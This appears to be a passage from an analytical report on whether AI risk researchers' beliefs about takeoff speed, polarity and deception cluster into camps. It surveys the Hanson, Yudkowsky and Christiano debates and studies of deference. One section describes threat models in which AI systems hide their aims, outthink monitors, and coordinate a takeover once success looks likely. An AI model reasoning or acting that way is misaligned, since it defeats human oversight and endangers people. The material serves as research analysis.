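Some entries in the table could reasonably have been classified differently. In his chat-room answers, Yudkowsky imagined DeepMind building AGI first, somebody else following within a year, and the technology then spreading to Facebook's laboratory, hobbyists and intelligence agencies, until one of them turned a system up far enough to kill everyone. Someone counting developers would call this multipolar. The table lists it as unipolar because a single AI kills everyone. The scenario also differs from the usual version of the sudden package, because the leading project is only three months to two years ahead. The danger is that the leading project can't align its own AI well enough in that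 time to stop the next group.

These limits matter less when assessing the reasons people give, because an unrepresentative speaker can still make a valid argument, and anyone can check it.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps its best tools to itself and improves them until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why anyone should find the same story more plausible when an AI takes the company's place.

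Hanson's historical test was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart had understood years earlier that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he ran a skilled team to do that. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools take thousands of small insights, most of which come from a large community of builders and users. He argued that a small team can't produce them all, however clever its first few ideas are.

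Hanson then listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead grows if past wins help a firm win again or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks if firms need one another's products or if information leaks. He thought early life had eliminated every rival form, while farming and industry had spread the gains more widely, mainly because information leaked much more easily. He expected this to continue.

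This argument about polarity doesn't start from takeoff speed, but the two are connected. Leaks protect followers only if they have time to use what leaks. If copying a rival's breakthrough takes six months, a six-week takeoff ends before anyone has copied anything, while a six-year takeoff leaves time to do it twelve times. So a fast takeoff does imply a single winner, provided that it is short compared with the time rivals need to catch up.

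Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added several of his own. Two of the factors he paid most attention to were how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, which he had added, and how much past wins help with the next ones, which was on Hanson's list. He thought such factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. Hanson replied that he didn't see why past wins should help AI more than they help teams of people with tools. They disagreed about that premise more than about what would follow from it.

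Later in the debate, Yudkowsky listed his positions, including a reason to expect a takeoff to look fast if it happens at all. A two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He called this range a narrow window. His argument seems to be that if we have no idea how many steps an AI needs to improve itself, it would be a coincidence if those steps took years or decades. This works only if nearly all the steps happen inside the computer. Hanson's thousands of small insights come from people using things, and a faster processor doesn't make them use things any faster.

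Yudkowsky added that he didn't need a takeoff of one week, and that one lasting two years would support the same argument. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that the rise would still happen in one place, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. The inference to a single winner is much weaker for a two-year takeoff, because the AI would have to rely on secrecy rather than speed to protect it from rivals, and people who believe in fast takeoff needn't believe that a project could stay hidden for so long. Another commenter pointed out that a longer takeoff also gives a second AI more time to start its own.

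Yudkowsky's two-year takeoff is also hard to classify. Its duration is slow, but it lacks the large effects along the way that people usually associate with a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky's two-year takeoff differs from this as much in who takes part as in how long it lasts.

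Yudkowsky also objected when Hanson used "unfriendly" to mean that one competitor dominates the rest. He wrote that a mind more powerful than all the others could still leave people alone. So he didn't treat a single winner as proof of hostile goals, even though the sudden package includes both.

Hanson and Yudkowsky may not have disagreed about polarity. In a comment on *Singletons Rule OK*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate, the economist James Miller suggested that they had different periods in mind. Hanson expected no group to dominate once people could run copies of human brains on computers, while Yudkowsky was talking about superintelligence. If there is a long gap between the two developments, as Miller thought likely, both could be right. The same person could then expect many powers in one decade and a single power later. If a survey question didn't specify the period, respondents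 would answer for whichever one came to mind first.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021

By 2021, the gradual side had a more precise argument. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano had written that if someone can raise the money to train an AI that takes over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone else to spend half as much six months earlier on an AI that merely transforms the world. Likewise, if an AI would give its owner decisive military power, a rival could have bought a large advantage sooner and for less money, and used it to take the owner's property.

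This is a good reason to doubt that a project could come from nowhere and win, but not to expect power to stay divided, because the rival who strikes first with a large military advantage might become the single winner instead. Christiano made a similar argument to Yudkowsky about speed. He said that if one system could take off in a day, another would have been able to do it in a month some years earlier, and would have gone first. But a month is still a fast takeoff, and that system's owner might have no equal afterward.

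Yudkowsky's main objection was that small differences in technology can produce enormous differences in effect. Nobody had built a version of Bitcoin a year earlier with 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions, and chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery without a tenth of our impact. He also thought Christiano was assuming alignment would be easy. A developer who can't trust its AI at full power can't use that power to defend itself, he argued, so the AI that wins is the one that runs at full power without anyone's permission. If so, the difficulty of alignment is a reason to expect a single winner, whatever the speed of takeoff.

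Even a perfectly smooth takeoff can produce a decisive lead, and Christiano's own illustration shows how. He described progress that accelerates continuously, with doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. Suppose that this pattern continues and that a rival follows exactly the same path six months behind:

| Months since the start | Leader's level | Rival's level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
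| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

The leader's head start stays the same length and neither side makes a sudden jump, but in less than a year the leader goes from 1.4 times as capable as its rival to almost nine times. The pattern would eventually stop, and in practice the rival might copy, buy or steal the leader's work. Still, the example supports Kokotajlo's claim that a soft takeoff can end with one winner. To conclude that gradual progress will leave many powers, one must also assume something else, such as leaks, trade or a later slowdown.

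Christiano answered the stories about lone inventors mostly by pointing to investment. He argued that large jumps happen when a big laboratory takes up a problem that one programmer had been working on, as he thought had happened with Go. He expected trillions of dollars to go into AI research before the end, and the easy improvements to be gone by then. He also said that investment in the hundreds of billions makes it hard for any one company to pull ahead. Heavy competitive investment is therefore a reason to expect both gradual progress and many powers.

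Yudkowsky disputed that premise. In his view, Christiano was describing a world without secrets, in which everyone knows which research will succeed and many companies are already funding it. He thought new technology more often comes from an odd prototype outside the main area of investment, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane. If he is right, both conclusions are weaker. This fits a pattern in which the two beliefs rest on a shared assumption better than one in which beliefs about speed directly support beliefs about polarity.

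Christiano's argument about self-improvement has a gap. He wrote that before AI is great at improving itself, it will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered that a tiny change in a mechanism can make a huge difference to the result, and gave a nuclear reactor as an example. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, but grows without limit if each leads to 1.001.

That is correct, but it doesn't show that the growth is fast. At a growth factor of 1.001 per cycle, doubling takes 693 cycles. That is about half a day if an AI needs a minute for each cycle of self-improvement, and about thirteen years if it needs a week. Growth sustains itself above the threshold, but whether anyone has time to react depends on the length of the cycle. Yudkowsky has other reasons to expect short cycles, such as an AI's access to its own code, but the comparison with a reactor isn't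 a reason to expect them.

The reasons people give in a debate may not be why they hold their views. One partial check is whether they would change their conclusion if the reason turned out to be wrong. Christiano's view of takeoff apparently depends on the argument he gave for it. He said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then suddenly started.

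Yudkowsky also conceded that AGI might come out of a crowded, competitive industry through many small improvements, but he added, "I do think everybody still dies in this case". His pessimism therefore doesn't depend on being right about takeoff, which counts against explaining it as a consequence of believing in foom. People who agreed with him about the dangers of AI could disagree with him completely about takeoff speed.

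### Hidden aims without a sudden takeoff

Christiano is the clearest example of mixing beliefs from both packages. *What failure looks like* describes many influence-seeking systems that spread through the economy and behave well for as long as that gains them power.

The essay also explains why such systems would be hard to remove. If people give more power to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain power. Monitoring works only while the monitors understand more than the systems they watch. Once AI can outthink people, the monitors have to be AI as well, and training may turn them into influence-seekers too. Stamping out every small failure can also backfire, because people may then never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them enough to act.

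The takeover needn't be violent. Generals might give an order and find that their automated army ignores it. So Christiano combines a gradual takeoff and many AI systems with AI that behaves well until it can seize control.

The combination is even clearer in his workshop talk. Christiano imagines AI already running factories and investment firms, writing most code and handling most law enforcement. He accepts that a lone AI might scheme against the human world, but thinks catastrophe is less likely to happen that way. He gives two reasons why the systems might want to take over, which are deceptive alignment and the possibility that taking over would get them higher scores in training than anything else.

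Having many AI systems seems to be a problem for this story, because they could police one another. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, raised this in a comment on the 2019 essay. He wrote that the most influential AI systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and compared them to the world's leaders, who could all launch coups on the same day but don't. Wei Dai replied that the AI systems might expect humans to take back their influence if they waited. He also pointed to the many Chinese commanders who became warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination.

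The talk answers Ngo's objection by comparing a takeover to a human revolt. Each AI has a reason to behave if it expects the others to stop or report it, but if it expects them to rebel, it has a reason to join them. Suppose an AI gains 1 by joining a successful takeover, 0 by joining a failed one and 0.4 by continuing to behave. It should join once it thinks the chance of success is above 40%. If a takeover needs half of all systems, nobody joining and everybody joining are both stable. People would see good behaviour until some shock pushed the AIs' estimates of success above 40%.

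Ngo argues that powerful systems might value their present position at 0.9, and would then need to be 90% sure of success. Dai replies that fear of losing that position brings the number back down. Neither point changes the basic result that a world of many AI systems can hide a common problem for as long as one AI could. This result depends on the systems having the same problem, as they might if developers trained them in similar ways. If their aims differed enough, some would side with the humans.

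Yudkowsky reasons in much the same way about a single AI. In the 2021 chat, he wrote that an AI able to conceal 95% of what it is doing will wait, while one able to conceal everything will strike. Its behaviour would therefore change all at once even if its ability to hide improved smoothly. This argument from deception to suddenness is sound as long as the AI is patient and judges its chances well, but it shows only that the attack would be sudden. The attack could still follow ten years of steady progress, which is roughly how Christiano uses the same idea.

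Christiano's gradual story could still end quickly. When Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that the 2019 essay seemed to leave out robot armies, Christiano agreed that they were an important part of the second scenario. He thought AI capable of catastrophe would probably arrive only shortly before progress became explosive, so people might lose control over about a year. He wrote that it wasn't clear anyone would care what had happened in 2048 if somebody had enclosed the sun in solar collectors by 2050.

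Caplan, who had no stake in either camp, accepted one of these beliefs without the other. On Econlib, he was answering a list that already treated concealment and rapid gains as separate claims. He agreed that AI could hide its real thoughts until it was nearly certain of victory. He disagreed with the next claim, about rapid gains in ability, and thought that Hanson had won the 2008 debate.

On this evidence, deception doesn't divide the camps the way takeoff does. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely AI is to try to deceive its overseers, but they probably disagree more about whether the overseers would find out in time. Christiano said in his talk that the two reasons he gave for a possible AI takeover had chances in the tens of percent, and that he expected clear experimental evidence in advance if the problems were real. In 2019 his median expectation was that people would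 solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected the operators of an early deceptive AI to notice that it avoided doing things they disliked, and to congratulate themselves on how good it was.

### Byrnes and Greenblatt, 2025

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that he was much closer to the old "foom" story of sudden takeoff than the vast majority of safety researchers were, since they thought it either extraordinarily unlikely or already disproved. He guessed that more than 95% of people working on AI safety, alignment and governance saw large language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. This is one person's impression of a field he disagrees with. If it's even roughly right, a survey today would find few people who expect a sudden takeoff, and that alone would weaken any correlation between beliefs about takeoff and other beliefs.

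He attributed the disagreement to other researchers expecting language models to scale up to superintelligence, which he didn't. The implied argument is that a new kind of AI could lead to a sudden takeoff. If today's systems don't lead to superintelligence, investment in them won't make the transition gradual, and a small team might find the missing idea and go very quickly from an unimpressive system to an unstoppable one.

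Greenblatt rejected this account of his view. He gave a 65% chance that AGI, if it arrives before 2035, will come basically from scaling language models, which leaves about a one in three chance of some other route. He gave only about a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence by scaling language models, and said he felt even more confused about that question. Yet he gave only about a 3% chance that a small team, with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. Even if all of that 3% fell in the futures where scaling language models doesn't produce AGI, it would be less than a tenth of them. So the disagreement about language models explains little of the disagreement about takeoff, at least between these two.

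His reasons for expecting a slower takeoff apply to any kind of AI. He argued that computing power drives progress, so developers will probably need a great deal of it when they first reach each new ability, and that people usually build a bad version of a technology before a good one. Anyone who argues that a new approach would bring a sudden takeoff must therefore also assume that the approach works on little hardware and that its early versions are either useless or unnoticed. Another commenter accepted most of this but expected a new approach to bring a somewhat faster takeoff. He thought the approach might also become useful abruptly, because the cost of having people check an AI's work disappears almost at once when the work no longer needs checking.

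Like the 2020 survey's scenarios, the 3% figure combines several beliefs. It covers only cases where a small team with little hardware achieves the rise in under two weeks, before any larger group gets there. Greenblatt thought some less extreme kinds of sudden progress were more likely. He gave about 10% to a jump worth at least two years of progress before AI can do all AI research, and 20% to one at any point before extreme superintelligence. He also found it plausible, though unlikely, that extra computing power would start to increase ability much more than it does now, which could take AI through the human range in months or perhaps weeks. None of these figures is an estimate of how likely one company was to end up in charge.

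In 2021, Christiano said that AI research would attract trillions of dollars before the end, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Greenblatt thought the huge investment since then favoured the gradual view by about two to one. On that rough estimate, someone who had been 50% confident in a sudden takeoff should drop to 33%, but someone at 90% should drop only to 82%, so two people could both update correctly on the same news and still be far apart.

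Greenblatt expects takeoff to last six months to a few years. The short end of that range is what many people would call fast, and the range includes the two years that Yudkowsky said in 2008 would be enough, so length doesn't cleanly separate Greenblatt from those who expect a sudden takeoff. They differ more on the circumstances. Greenblatt expects big, well-funded developers and weaker versions of each system first, while the takeoff in Yudkowsky's two-year scenario happened in secret.

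Greenblatt said that most of his work assumes a relatively slow takeoff. His comments don't discuss deception, but he does that work at an organisation that plans for AI scheming against its users, so he presumably takes the combination of slow takeoff and deception seriously. Ngo and two colleagues argued in 2024 that AI trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people for higher reward, pursue unintended goals and appear aligned when it wasn't. Neither example shows what most researchers expect, but both fit the DeepMind team's ratings, in which some members doubted fast gains but still thought training could give an AI goals its makers didn't intend.

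## Whom researchers defer to, and how influence could be told from argument

Christiano and Yudkowsky gave detailed reasons for their views when they debated. Many people who worry about AI haven't worked through those reasons, and hold a view partly because they trust someone who holds it. If researchers defer this way to a few people who disagree with one another, camps could form even though most members never weighed the arguments.

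### Whom forum users named

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum users about whom they deferred to on AI timelines, meaning when very capable AI will arrive. Respondents named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, and could name themselves if they relied on their own judgement. Clarke was also one of the three people behind the 2020 survey of catastrophe scenarios.

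Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher whose "Bio Anchors" report estimates the computing power that advanced AI will need by comparing it with brains and evolution. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came next, each with at least about twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Ninety-one people with three choices each could make at most 273 mentions, so these ratios imply that nobody outside the top six answers got more than about 16.

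Clarke and McCaffary also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed a little, but the same names stayed at the top.

The analysts then grouped some of the names because they thought that certain people's views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Their "Open Philanthropy cluster" contains Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report, their "MIRI cluster" contains Yudkowsky and MIRI, and Kokotajlo has his own cluster. The analysts chose these groups by judgement and said that other groupings were possible, so the clusters aren't independent evidence of the two lineages. The clusters also consist of people whom respondents trusted, so they don't show whether the respondents fall into groups.

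The anonymised answers are public and would allow a better test. If respondents were loyal to one lineage, those who named Cotra should also have named Christiano or Karnofsky more often than chance predicts, and Yudkowsky less often. The chance level has to account for the limit of three names per respondent. Suppose everyone picked three names at random from ten equally popular ones. Each name would be on 30% of the lists, so if the choices were independent, any two names would appear together on 9% of them, or about 8 lists out of 91. With the limit, they would appear together on one in fifteen, or about 6 lists. An analyst who overlooked the limit would mistake this difference for a slight rivalry between every pair of names.

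Even a clear result would be weak evidence about researchers' views on takeoff, polarity or deception. Anyone could answer the survey, and Clarke and McCaffary doubted that the sample represented even the forums' users. Someone might also trust Cotra on AI timelines but Yudkowsky on whether AI will hide its aims.

Respondents may have deferred more than they admitted. Commenters suggested that respondents liked to think they had their own views, and might claim to even in an anonymous survey. One commenter suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to the popular ones, in which case counting names underestimates the influence of the top few. The line between deferring and judging for oneself is also vague. Someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model could reasonably answer either "myself" or "Cotra".

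### One opinion that looks like many

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), which announced the survey, Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quoted timelines had worked to form their own. People might then be treating each other's views as separate evidence when those views all came from the same ten or so people. He expected this to make people overconfident, and thought that those who talk to each other most might converge without good reason. He said the same problem probably affected estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

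Suppose that a hundred people each copy a date from one of ten equally good forecasters, whose errors are independent. If ten people copy each forecaster, the average of the hundred dates is only as reliable as the average of the original ten. If fifty people copy one forecaster and the rest spread themselves evenly over the other nine, the number of independent forecasts that would be equally reliable is

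1 / (0.5² + 9 × (0.5/9)²) ≈ 3.6

A hundred people would seem to have looked into the question, but their average would be worth fewer than four opinions.

A commenter described such a chain. In 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to pass a certain threshold, and when he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people. They were also relying on others, and they traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. So deference can lead people to the right answer, but here the agreement of a dozen people was hardly better evidence than Hassabis's word alone.

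Copying can create camps because people can copy several beliefs at once. Suppose that half of all researchers copy one person's views and the other half copy another's. Any two beliefs on which those two people differ will then correlate perfectly, either positively or negatively, because every researcher holds one of only two sets of views. This would be true of takeoff and polarity, and also of takeoff and the best diet, even if no argument connected them.

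People may also move away from the views of those they distrust. Another commenter called this "anti-deference" and worried that researchers might become more confident that AGI is near because Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, says it isn't. If members of one camp reacted this way to the other's leaders, the gap between the camps would grow even though neither side had learned anything about AI.

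Clarke doesn't count it as deference when someone examines another person's argument and finds it convincing. A reader replied that people have trouble telling whether they were convinced or deferred. If an expert says that AI is ten years away for certain technical reasons, listeners may feel that the reasons persuaded them when they mostly trusted the expert. They have also heard only some of the arguments, and the expert may not have mentioned the counterarguments. Deference is therefore difficult to measure by asking people about it.

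Some people recognise afterwards that they were deferring. One commenter read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and thought his case about unfriendly AI made sense, but recalled mostly deferring to him because he seemed so much smarter. Although this is one person's recollection, it is closer to the packages of beliefs than the survey is, because it concerns the danger from AI rather than timelines.

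People also don't always defer to the most popular names. On the LessWrong copy of Clarke's post, one reader said he had stopped relying on Cotra's model and now deferred to a simple model of his own that fitted past progress. Another reader thought Cotra's was still the best public model by many measures.

### The dispute about deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity could hope for little more than to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought some readers, especially newcomers, were more frightened than the arguments justified.

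Garfinkel supported this with a list of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power finding the key insight. Garfinkel himself called these examples cherry-picked, and Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the first prediction. The examples are evidence that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but readers can't tell from them how often he was right.

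Garfinkel's comments on takeoff also suggest how the sudden package could have spread. He says that early presentations of AI risk often began by arguing for a fast takeoff, which could give one AI a decisive advantage, and then built the rest of the case on that. People who learned the subject from those texts encountered the beliefs about speed and polarity as two steps of one argument. Some presumably followed the argument and accepted it, while others just trusted the author, but both groups would have ended up with the same package.

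Richard Ngo, whose views on deception came up in the debates, objected strongly to the post. He thought that people who break new ground will always have a mixed record, and that those who make few bold claims look reliable mainly because they have had few chances to be wrong. He thought deference is most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that people should defer to coherent worldviews, which are rare, rather than to answers on individual questions.

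Rohin Shah replied that the exact probabilities can matter enormously. If Yudkowsky thinks there is a 99.99% chance that AI kills everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000. Shah put the chance of doom below 50%, so by his estimate the value of such work falls by less than half. Ngo answered that anyone who uses Yudkowsky's probability should also adopt his apparent view that money can do very little about AI, or the comparison makes no sense.

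Ngo may be right about how to make decisions, but anyone who follows his advice will take on a package. He gave an example of someone who thinks Yudkowsky's key claims are 10% likely, while Yudkowsky thinks they are 90% likely. This person halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, then gives the result a weight of 30%:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

The person's confidence has roughly doubled. If they used the same weights for takeoff and polarity, their confidence in both beliefs would rise together, even if they saw no connection between them.

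This kind of deference can make beliefs correlate without dividing people into camps. Suppose one worldview gives a 90% probability to a fast takeoff and 90% to a single winner, another gives 10% to each, and everyone mixes the two worldviews in different proportions. If the proportions were spread evenly, the two beliefs would correlate perfectly, but there would be no gap between groups. Deference would produce two camps only if most people leaned heavily towards one worldview or the other. If people chose whom to trust separately on each question, the two beliefs might not correlate at all.

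Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported the post's conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves. But he still thought that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people beyond the effect of his arguments. His main evidence was that the "Death with Dignity" essay caused a large reaction, though it contained no substantial new arguments.

This hints at deference, but readers can react to someone's despair without changing their beliefs. Some were probably upset to learn how pessimistic Yudkowsky had become, and others may have already agreed with him. To show that readers deferred to him, someone would have had to record their estimates before and after the essay appeared.

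### Shared forums, funders and co-authors

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines the community's structure, covering web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It begins with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, chooses a career after following discussions on the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. It also describes how grants from the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived foundation of cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, strengthened the community.

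This is good evidence that many people in the field share texts, advisers and funders. But Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community develops and sustains itself, not how its members' beliefs about takeoff or polarity vary. They also describe one community formed from several overlapping ones, rather than two rival camps. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn that relying heavily on trust and reputation risks an "epistemic monoculture", in which everybody thinks alike.

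*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, is evidence against such a monoculture. Many of the experts held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to standard views than expected, and thought the field was more split on important questions than outsiders might suppose. Sharing forums and funders evidently didn't make everyone agree, though 17 people are too few to show whether those who disagreed formed groups.

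In a much larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) analysed co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms. Nearly everyone discussed so far would be on the safety side, so this division differs from the alleged split over takeoff.

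The method also exaggerates the separation. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the balance of safety and ethics keywords in it, then scored authors by their papers. An author counts as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics only if none of their papers contain the other field's keywords. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can therefore never have written a paper together, because it would have changed at least one of their labels to "mixed". Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks whose labels or connections they had shuffled, but this can't correct for the exaggeration because shuffling breaks the link between an author's label and the papers that produced it.

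The same problem would affect a study of camps within AI safety. If it classified researchers by their joint work, co-authors would tend to end up in the same camp whatever they privately thought. The study would need another source for its labels, such as a survey of researchers' beliefs.

There is some direct evidence that mentors and employers affect safety researchers' choices. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), many AI safety and ethics researchers reported tensions with mentors, institutions or sectors over research that involves collecting data from people. But these tensions were about methods, and a researcher can defer to a supervisor on how to run a project without changing their mind about takeoff.

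### How Gordon and Dahl looked for camps among economists

Economists also have a reputation for dividing into schools. People traditionally associate Chicago with free markets, and MIT and Harvard with more support for government intervention. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, tested whether 41 prominent economists divided this way. The panel represented seven leading departments equally and responded to 80 statements on economic questions over about a year. Members could agree, disagree or say they were uncertain, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

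Only 6% of the panellists' responses went against the consensus on a question, and 32 of the 80 questions had no such responses. On questions with a large academic literature, the share of uncertain answers was about 25 percentage points lower than on questions with none, and the share that rejected the consensus was about 8 points lower.

Individual panellists did differ in how often they agreed with the consensus, disagreed with it or were uncertain. But an economist who often dissents isn't necessarily part of a school. Members of a school should dissent on the same questions and in the same direction, so Gordon and Dahl looked at pairs of economists:

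1. They scored each answer 1 if it matched the consensus, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if the person was uncertain.
2. They subtracted the score they would expect from anyone on that question, so that two people wouldn't look similar just because both had agreed with something obvious.
3. They calculated how strongly the remaining scores correlated for each pair, which gave 820 correlations.
4. They tested whether the correlations were higher when the two people had something in common, such as a department, a PhD programme or an area of expertise.

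Working in the same department raised the correlation by 0.008, as did having a PhD from the same school, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Having the same expertise raised it by 0.038. All the shared traits together explained about 2% of the variation between pairs of economists.

These results are precise enough to rule out strong schools. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.04 for both workplace and training. Suppose that the panel had contained two equal camps, with a correlation of 0.3 between members of the same camp and none between members of different camps. If each department had belonged entirely to one camp, colleagues would have averaged 0.3 and other pairs about 0.15. That difference is more than three times the upper limit. (The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because each economist appears in 40 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.)

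Gordon and Dahl also searched for groups without using information about background. Using several clustering methods, they found no division into two or a few camps of roughly equal size, only weak signs that three or four individuals differed from everyone else and from one another. On the questions most likely to divide free-market economists from the rest, they found no sign that some people consistently gave the free-market answer while others consistently gave the opposite.

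However, economists' confidence did vary with where they trained. After adjusting for other differences, economists with PhDs from Chicago rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher than those from Berkeley, and MIT graduates rated theirs about 1.3 points higher than the Berkeley group. In a debate, two confident people from rival departments could make their profession look more divided than it is, and the same might be true in AI risk.

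Critics have questioned how much the panel can show. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists: Not* cites a survey of economics professors in which only 49.3% opposed raising the minimum wage, and those who voted Democratic often answered quite differently from those who voted Republican. A small, selected panel that answers mostly uncontroversial questions will tend to hide such differences.

Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016) reanalysed the same panel and found that its members' beliefs did line up with ideology, and that economists who were closer in the profession's social network tended to be closer ideologically. Van Gunten and colleagues called this pattern "alignment" and argued that it described the profession better than either consensus or polarisation into separate factions. Van Gunten (2023), in *Mapping economists’ belief spaces using survey data*, also found alignment in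 a representative survey, even though economists agreed fairly often on the questions involved.

Economists' answers can correlate along a political scale without the economists forming distinct camps. A study of AI risk researchers would therefore need to test for both correlated answers and distinct camps.

### What a similar study of AI risk researchers would need

One question each on takeoff, polarity and deception would be too few to compare two researchers meaningfully. Gordon and Dahl could compare two people across 80 answers, and even then chance alone would often produce a correlation of 0.1 in either direction. A similar study would need several dozen statements covering different aspects of each belief.

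| Data needed | Reason | Closest existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Several people from each of many employers, including both alleged lineages | Six people from each of seven employers would give 861 pairs, 105 of them colleagues | Bensinger's 2021 survey, with five respondents who said they worked at MIRI |
| Several dozen separate statements with defined terms | Combined scenarios hide which beliefs go together | The DeepMind team's ratings of 43 claims |
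| Each person's answers, kept together under a code | Averages can't show which beliefs the same people hold | The 2020 LessWrong forecasts |
| Employers, mentors, funders and first texts, with dates | Someone's current employer is a poor record of their lineage | Employer only, in Bensinger's survey |
| Each person's own impression, their final view, and whom they trusted | The difference between the first two measures deference | Clarke and McCaffary, on timelines only |
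| Some questions with no bearing on AI risk | Shared answers to these would point to shared background | CaML's polls, without individual answers |
| Views from before each person joined their employer | Colleagues may have agreed already | The 2020 survey, which asked how views had changed since people entered the field |

The fifth row relies on Ngo's distinction, made in his reply to Garfinkel, between a person's own impression and their final view. A person might judge from the evidence that a fast takeoff is 70% likely, then settle on 40% after noticing that most experts disagree. If one researcher reports the first number and a colleague reports the second, they will seem to disagree even though they may have reasoned the same way. Asking everyone for both numbers would also show whether packages are stronger in people's final views than in their own impressions, as they should be if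 deference creates them.

The unrelated questions could include one about quantum mechanics. Garfinkel lists the case for the many-worlds interpretation among ideas that people associate with the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. The interpretation has no obvious bearing on how fast AI will improve. If people who accepted it were also much more likely to expect a fast takeoff, the reason would probably be a shared background rather than an argument from one to the other. They might still have considered each idea carefully, so the correlation would be evidence of a common source more than of deference.

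AI risk researchers could have camps even though economists don't. Gordon and Dahl found that economists disagreed most where the literature was thin, and nobody has yet observed a takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Researchers therefore have to rely more on background assumptions, which leaves more room for teachers and colleagues to influence them.

### Disagreement among colleagues

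Researchers who share an employer don't always agree. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Two of them gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder, an AI that can take over an AI company's programming work, so one expected to wait almost twice as long as the other. The DeepMind team was similarly divided over takeoff, one of the three main variables in this report.

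The two-year disagreement at AI Futures rules out complete conformity there, but it doesn't establish that employers have little influence across the field, because two years may be large or small compared with the differences between employers. Two answers that are two years apart suggest a standard deviation of about 1.4 years among colleagues, or a variance of 2. If employers' average median dates had a standard deviation of five years, employer would account for 25 / (25 + 2), or about 93%, of the variance in people's dates. If that standard deviation were one year, employer would account for only a third.

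### What people believed before they joined

Suppose a survey found a strong link between employer and belief, with the average researcher giving a fast takeoff 70% at one institute and 30% at another. The researchers might already have held these views when they arrived. Or they might all have arrived at about 50%, and each group then moved 20 points towards its colleagues' opinion. Today's answers would be the same in both cases, so a larger sample wouldn't show which had happened. Van Gunten and colleagues faced the same difficulty with economists. They tentatively suggested that economists choose co-authors who think like them, but allowed that co-authors might also reinforce one another's beliefs.

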